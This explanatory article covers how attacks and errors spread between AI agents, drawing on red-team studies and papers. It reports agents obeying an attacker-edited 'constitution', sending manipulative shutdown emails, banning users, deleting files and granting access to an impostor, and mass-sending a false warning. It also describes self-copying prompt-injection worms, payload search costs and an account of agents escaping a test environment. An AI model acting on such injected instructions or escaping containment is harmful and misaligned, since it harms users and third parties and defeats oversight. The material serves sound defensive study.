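Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory files and email. The agents could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. They talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. This setup went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep strangers out of an agent's chat channels.

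### The constitution that a stranger could edit

1. A researcher who didn't own Ash proposed that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The document itself stayed on GitHub, where the researcher could change it at any time.
2. The researcher added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to test other agents' security by trying to get them to shut down.
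3. The researcher reminded Ash to follow the constitution. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied.
4. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to make it shut down. It also removed people from the server because a table in the constitution listed them as banned.
5. Ash sent Jarvis the link and explained the document, although nobody had asked it to.

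An agent named Ash treated a page controlled by an attacker as the server's rules, then sent the link to a second agent, Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control to Jarvis. The case shows only that Jarvis received the link, not that it followed the rules on the page, so it is better evidence that Jarvis was exposed to the attack than that the attacker controlled it.

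### A false emergency and an hour of replies

In another test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash detected that the account's user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory and settings files on request, and gave the researcher administrative access.

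On 19 February, after the two weeks of testing, another researcher used the same trick to spread a false warning:

1. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named man was trying to harm him and all Jews.
2. She asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook, the social network for agents.
3. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and others. It couldn't post on Moltbook because its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.
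4. Within minutes, several people who had received the warning contacted the researcher to ask about it.

In the third incident, a researcher, without making any false claim, told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They did so for about an hour, wrote a skill for coordinating agents, and then stopped. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. In an earlier attempt, Flux had mistaken its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two.

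### What the agents resisted

One researcher tried to use an agent to start a worm. He asked it to publish a fake system update with encoded instructions for other agents. Those agents were to email their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false story about deleted data. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image or claimed to have turned off its safeguards.

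Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email whose sender claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was poor because they asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account, where an impostor would also have said he was Andy. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

Caution also spread between the same two agents. A researcher had asked each of them separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the requests looked like social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have retained the warning after the session.

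These cases show that the failures are possible, but not how often they happen. The researchers didn't aim to measure that or to document every failed attempt. The study had no control group of agents that worked alone, so it can't show how much contact between agents added to the risk. Ash was at the centre of all three incidents above, but this doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is less safe than Claude, because people may have spent more time attacking Ash. With only six agents, a chain of infections could not have become very long.

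### Four routes from one agent to another

| Route | How a failure spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in peers | An agent accepts another agent's message without checking it | Doug and Mira treat each other's agreement as evidence |
| Shared files or memory | Several agents read the same false or hostile content | Ash gives Jarvis the link to the constitution |
| Delegated authority | An agent uses powers that someone else gave it | Ash emails its contacts and removes people from the server |
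| Repeated work | One agent's answer becomes another's next task | Ash and Flux reply to each other for an hour |

Delegated authority matters most in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes an attack on the information these systems use to coordinate. During an ordinary user request, an agent reads a hostile web page or local file, and the content changes which agent acts next or what it has to do. Even if the agent that reads the content cannot run code, the orchestrator can pass the job to one that can. The paper reports that the attack worked on models and frameworks that had withstood earlier kinds of prompt injection.

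A step limit on each agent may not stop two agents from replying to each other endlessly, because every incoming message can start a new task and reset the step count. Preventing such loops requires a limit on the conversation as a whole.

### Copied instructions and copied errors

Agents can spread instructions, such as "send this warning to everyone", and wrong information, which other agents reuse because it seems relevant to their work. In one example of wrong information, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing her secret. Ash tried to do so and later posted about it on Moltbook. An agent outside the lab then put Ash on a list of offenders for stealing the researcher's password, which Ash hadn't done.

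A system can block copied instructions by treating other agents' messages as data or by limiting what the receiving agent can do. Neither measure stops copied errors. Stopping those requires checking the information itself, as with the false account number in the supplier's email.

Researchers first showed in 2024 that hostile instructions could copy themselves from agent to agent. Morris II, a worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, attacked email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains. A retrieved prompt could make the assistant include a copy of itself in outgoing mail. *Prompt Infection* (2024) found that self-copying prompts did better than ordinary injections in most of its multi-agent tests. Labelling messages from other agents reduced the spread considerably when combined with other defences.

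*AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on OpenClaw in its default configuration. An attacker only needs to post in a chat channel that the agent reads. The agent saves the payload in its files, the payload takes effect when the next session starts, and the agent then sends it to other agents.

### When does an outbreak grow?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. As with the copied code in EVOMAL, the threshold for growth is 1. A simple version is

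    R = c × w × a

where c is the number of unaffected agents that read an affected agent's output, w is the chance that the output carries the payload, and a is the chance that a reader adopts it.

Suppose an attacker gets a false payment instruction into the office assistant. Its files go to assistants at eight other firms, half of the files carry the instruction, and 60% of the assistants that read it adopt it. Then

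    R = 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4

If each of those assistants also has eight new readers, the expected total after three rounds of sharing is

    1 + 2.4 + 2.4² + 2.4³ ≈ 23

A filter that catches three-quarters of the copies reduces R to 0.6. The outbreak then tends to die out, with an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 affected assistants, including the first. In this example, a filter has to catch more than 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%, of the copies to bring R below 1. Sharing files with three firms instead of eight would also reduce R enough, to 0.9.

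Making each agent less likely to adopt a payload reduces a, and a modest improvement can be enough to take R below 1. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the case when it argues that fixing individual agents cannot resolve such collective risks. But an agent that is safe enough on its own may still be too likely to spread a payload when it has fifty readers.

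R is also only an average, and one agent whose files all the others read can cause most of the infections. R also falls during an outbreak as unaffected agents run out. Where agents run on different models, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single number with a matrix, which can record how readily each kind of agent affects every other kind.

### Infections carried by ordinary files

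The best measurements of R here come from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which tested OpenClaw assistants that could not message each other and had no shared memory. Simulated users asked their own assistants to read, write and edit files, and then passed the files on. The attacker could plant a payload in one file at the start. The payload contained instructions to remember a goal, such as promoting a product, and to send every file the assistant wrote through the attacker's web service. The service added a fresh copy of the payload to each file.

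The researchers ran 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. The goals in the main test were mostly harmless preferences or false beliefs. Another test used only dangerous goals, such as weakening a security control. In the table, a fourth hand-off means the attack infected a fourth assistant in a chain.

| Model | Assistants infected, mixed goals | Runs reaching a fourth hand-off | Assistants infected, dangerous goals | Runs reaching a fourth hand-off |
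|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 27% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 83% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 91% | 39% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on Luna and at least 90% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions.

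These rates are for attacks tuned to each model. An automated search found a working payload for GPT-OSS-120B after 109 trial runs, which cost $1.71 in model use, but needed 4,002 runs and about $199 for Luna. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs without meeting their target. The attack therefore cost more against better models, though $199 is still cheap.

The attack also depended heavily on the outside service. In a variant without it, which the researchers developed only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, infected assistants left the payload out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hand-off and about 65% at the next two. The later figures come from few files, but they suggest that restricting outside connections would greatly slow the spread.

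As with the zombie agents, clearing the memory isn't enough while the source remains, which here means every infected file still in circulation. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps.

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported self-copying prompt injections in its own adversarial training but saw no effect outside simulated tools. The experiments likewise show that such an outbreak is possible, but they are not evidence that one has happened among people's assistants.

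### One false claim in a team

Errors can spread just as far without a self-copying instruction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through six frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

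The researchers then sent false claims as ordinary messages, which is closer to what an outsider could do. A plain claim rarely reached the final result, except in one framework's maths tasks, where it did so 46.7% of the time. Presenting the claim as company policy gave the agents no better reason to believe it, but raised the success rate to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

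The spread also depended heavily on where the claim entered. In teams where a manager agent exchanges messages with several workers, a false claim given to the manager infected every agent, while one given to a worker infected only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

Xie and colleagues give a condition for when an error starts to grow:

    β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one affected agent in a round, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it. The matrix A records which agents read which other agents' messages, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly those connections feed back into each other.

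If five agents all read each other's messages, ρ(A) is 4. If four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, ρ(A) is 2. Suppose the agents are equally careful in both teams, with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5. In the first team, βρ(A) is 0.8, which is above δ, so the error grows. In the second, it is 0.4, which is below δ, so the error dies out.

In the researchers' main fits to their data, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so the agents almost never dropped an error once they had adopted it. The condition also doesn't cover every danger. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0 and the error can't multiply, but it can still travel from the first agent to the last and spoil the result. The researchers call their risk measure a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

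Testing how each agent handles faulty input may give better forecasts of how errors spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined such measurements into a model of the whole team. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, the team model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit.

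### What checking costs

Xie and colleagues also built a checker that sits between the agents. It breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns any contradicted claim to the sender for correction. The fast version passes uncertain claims on with a warning, the balanced version verifies those from the most influential agents, and the strict version verifies them all. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. It includes AGrail, an existing filter that judges whole messages.

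| Defence | Results without the false claim | Usable results without the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Checker, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Checker, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Checker, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

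AGrail kept most false claims out of the final result, but usually by preventing the team from producing anything useful. The strict checker used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one for a gain of five percentage points. The extra tokens may be worth using before a large payment but not for a routine summary.

When the strict version still found errors but no longer blocked them, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence.

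According to the paper's abstract, the checker prevents infection in at least 89% of runs, but this is an average. In LangGraph, the fast version blocked only 58.3% of claims presented as company policy. The researchers also wrote the knowledge base that the checker consulted, whereas a real firm's records may not contain the facts needed to check a claim. The attacks did not adapt to the checker.

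### Isolation, signatures and a second source

Isolation reduces the number of agents a failure can reach. A firm can give each agent its own memory, restrict which outside addresses it can contact, and require approval before it shares files. These measures would hinder both the constitution attack and the file-borne payload. But they would also have kept Doug from warning Mira and, in another test, from teaching Mira how to download research papers. Restrictions can also fail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites the OpenAI agents that escaped a filtered test environment in 2026 and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone detected them.

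Authentication proves who sent a message, for example through a cryptographic signature or an account ID that users can't change. If Ash had checked the account ID in every channel, the false "Chris" would have failed in the private channel as well. But somebody has to issue and replace the keys, and an owner who loses access needs another way to prove who they are. Doug and Mira rejected every alternative proof the supposed Andy offered, so they would have locked out a real owner too.

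A message with a valid signature can still be false. The emergency warning came from Ash, so a signature on it would have been valid. Likewise, if an attacker has deceived Northfield's assistant, that assistant can send the office assistant a correctly signed message with the wrong account number. Signatures can help an error spread if agents skip other checks because the sender is verified.

Independent verification checks whether the claim itself is true. If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they consult the same faulty source, both can miss the same 10%, and the second check then adds no protection. Using a different model for the second check doesn't help if both models read the same false supplier record.

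Checking every message between agents as carefully as a new account number would remove much of the benefit of using several agents. Independent verification therefore makes most sense before payments, deletions and mass messages.
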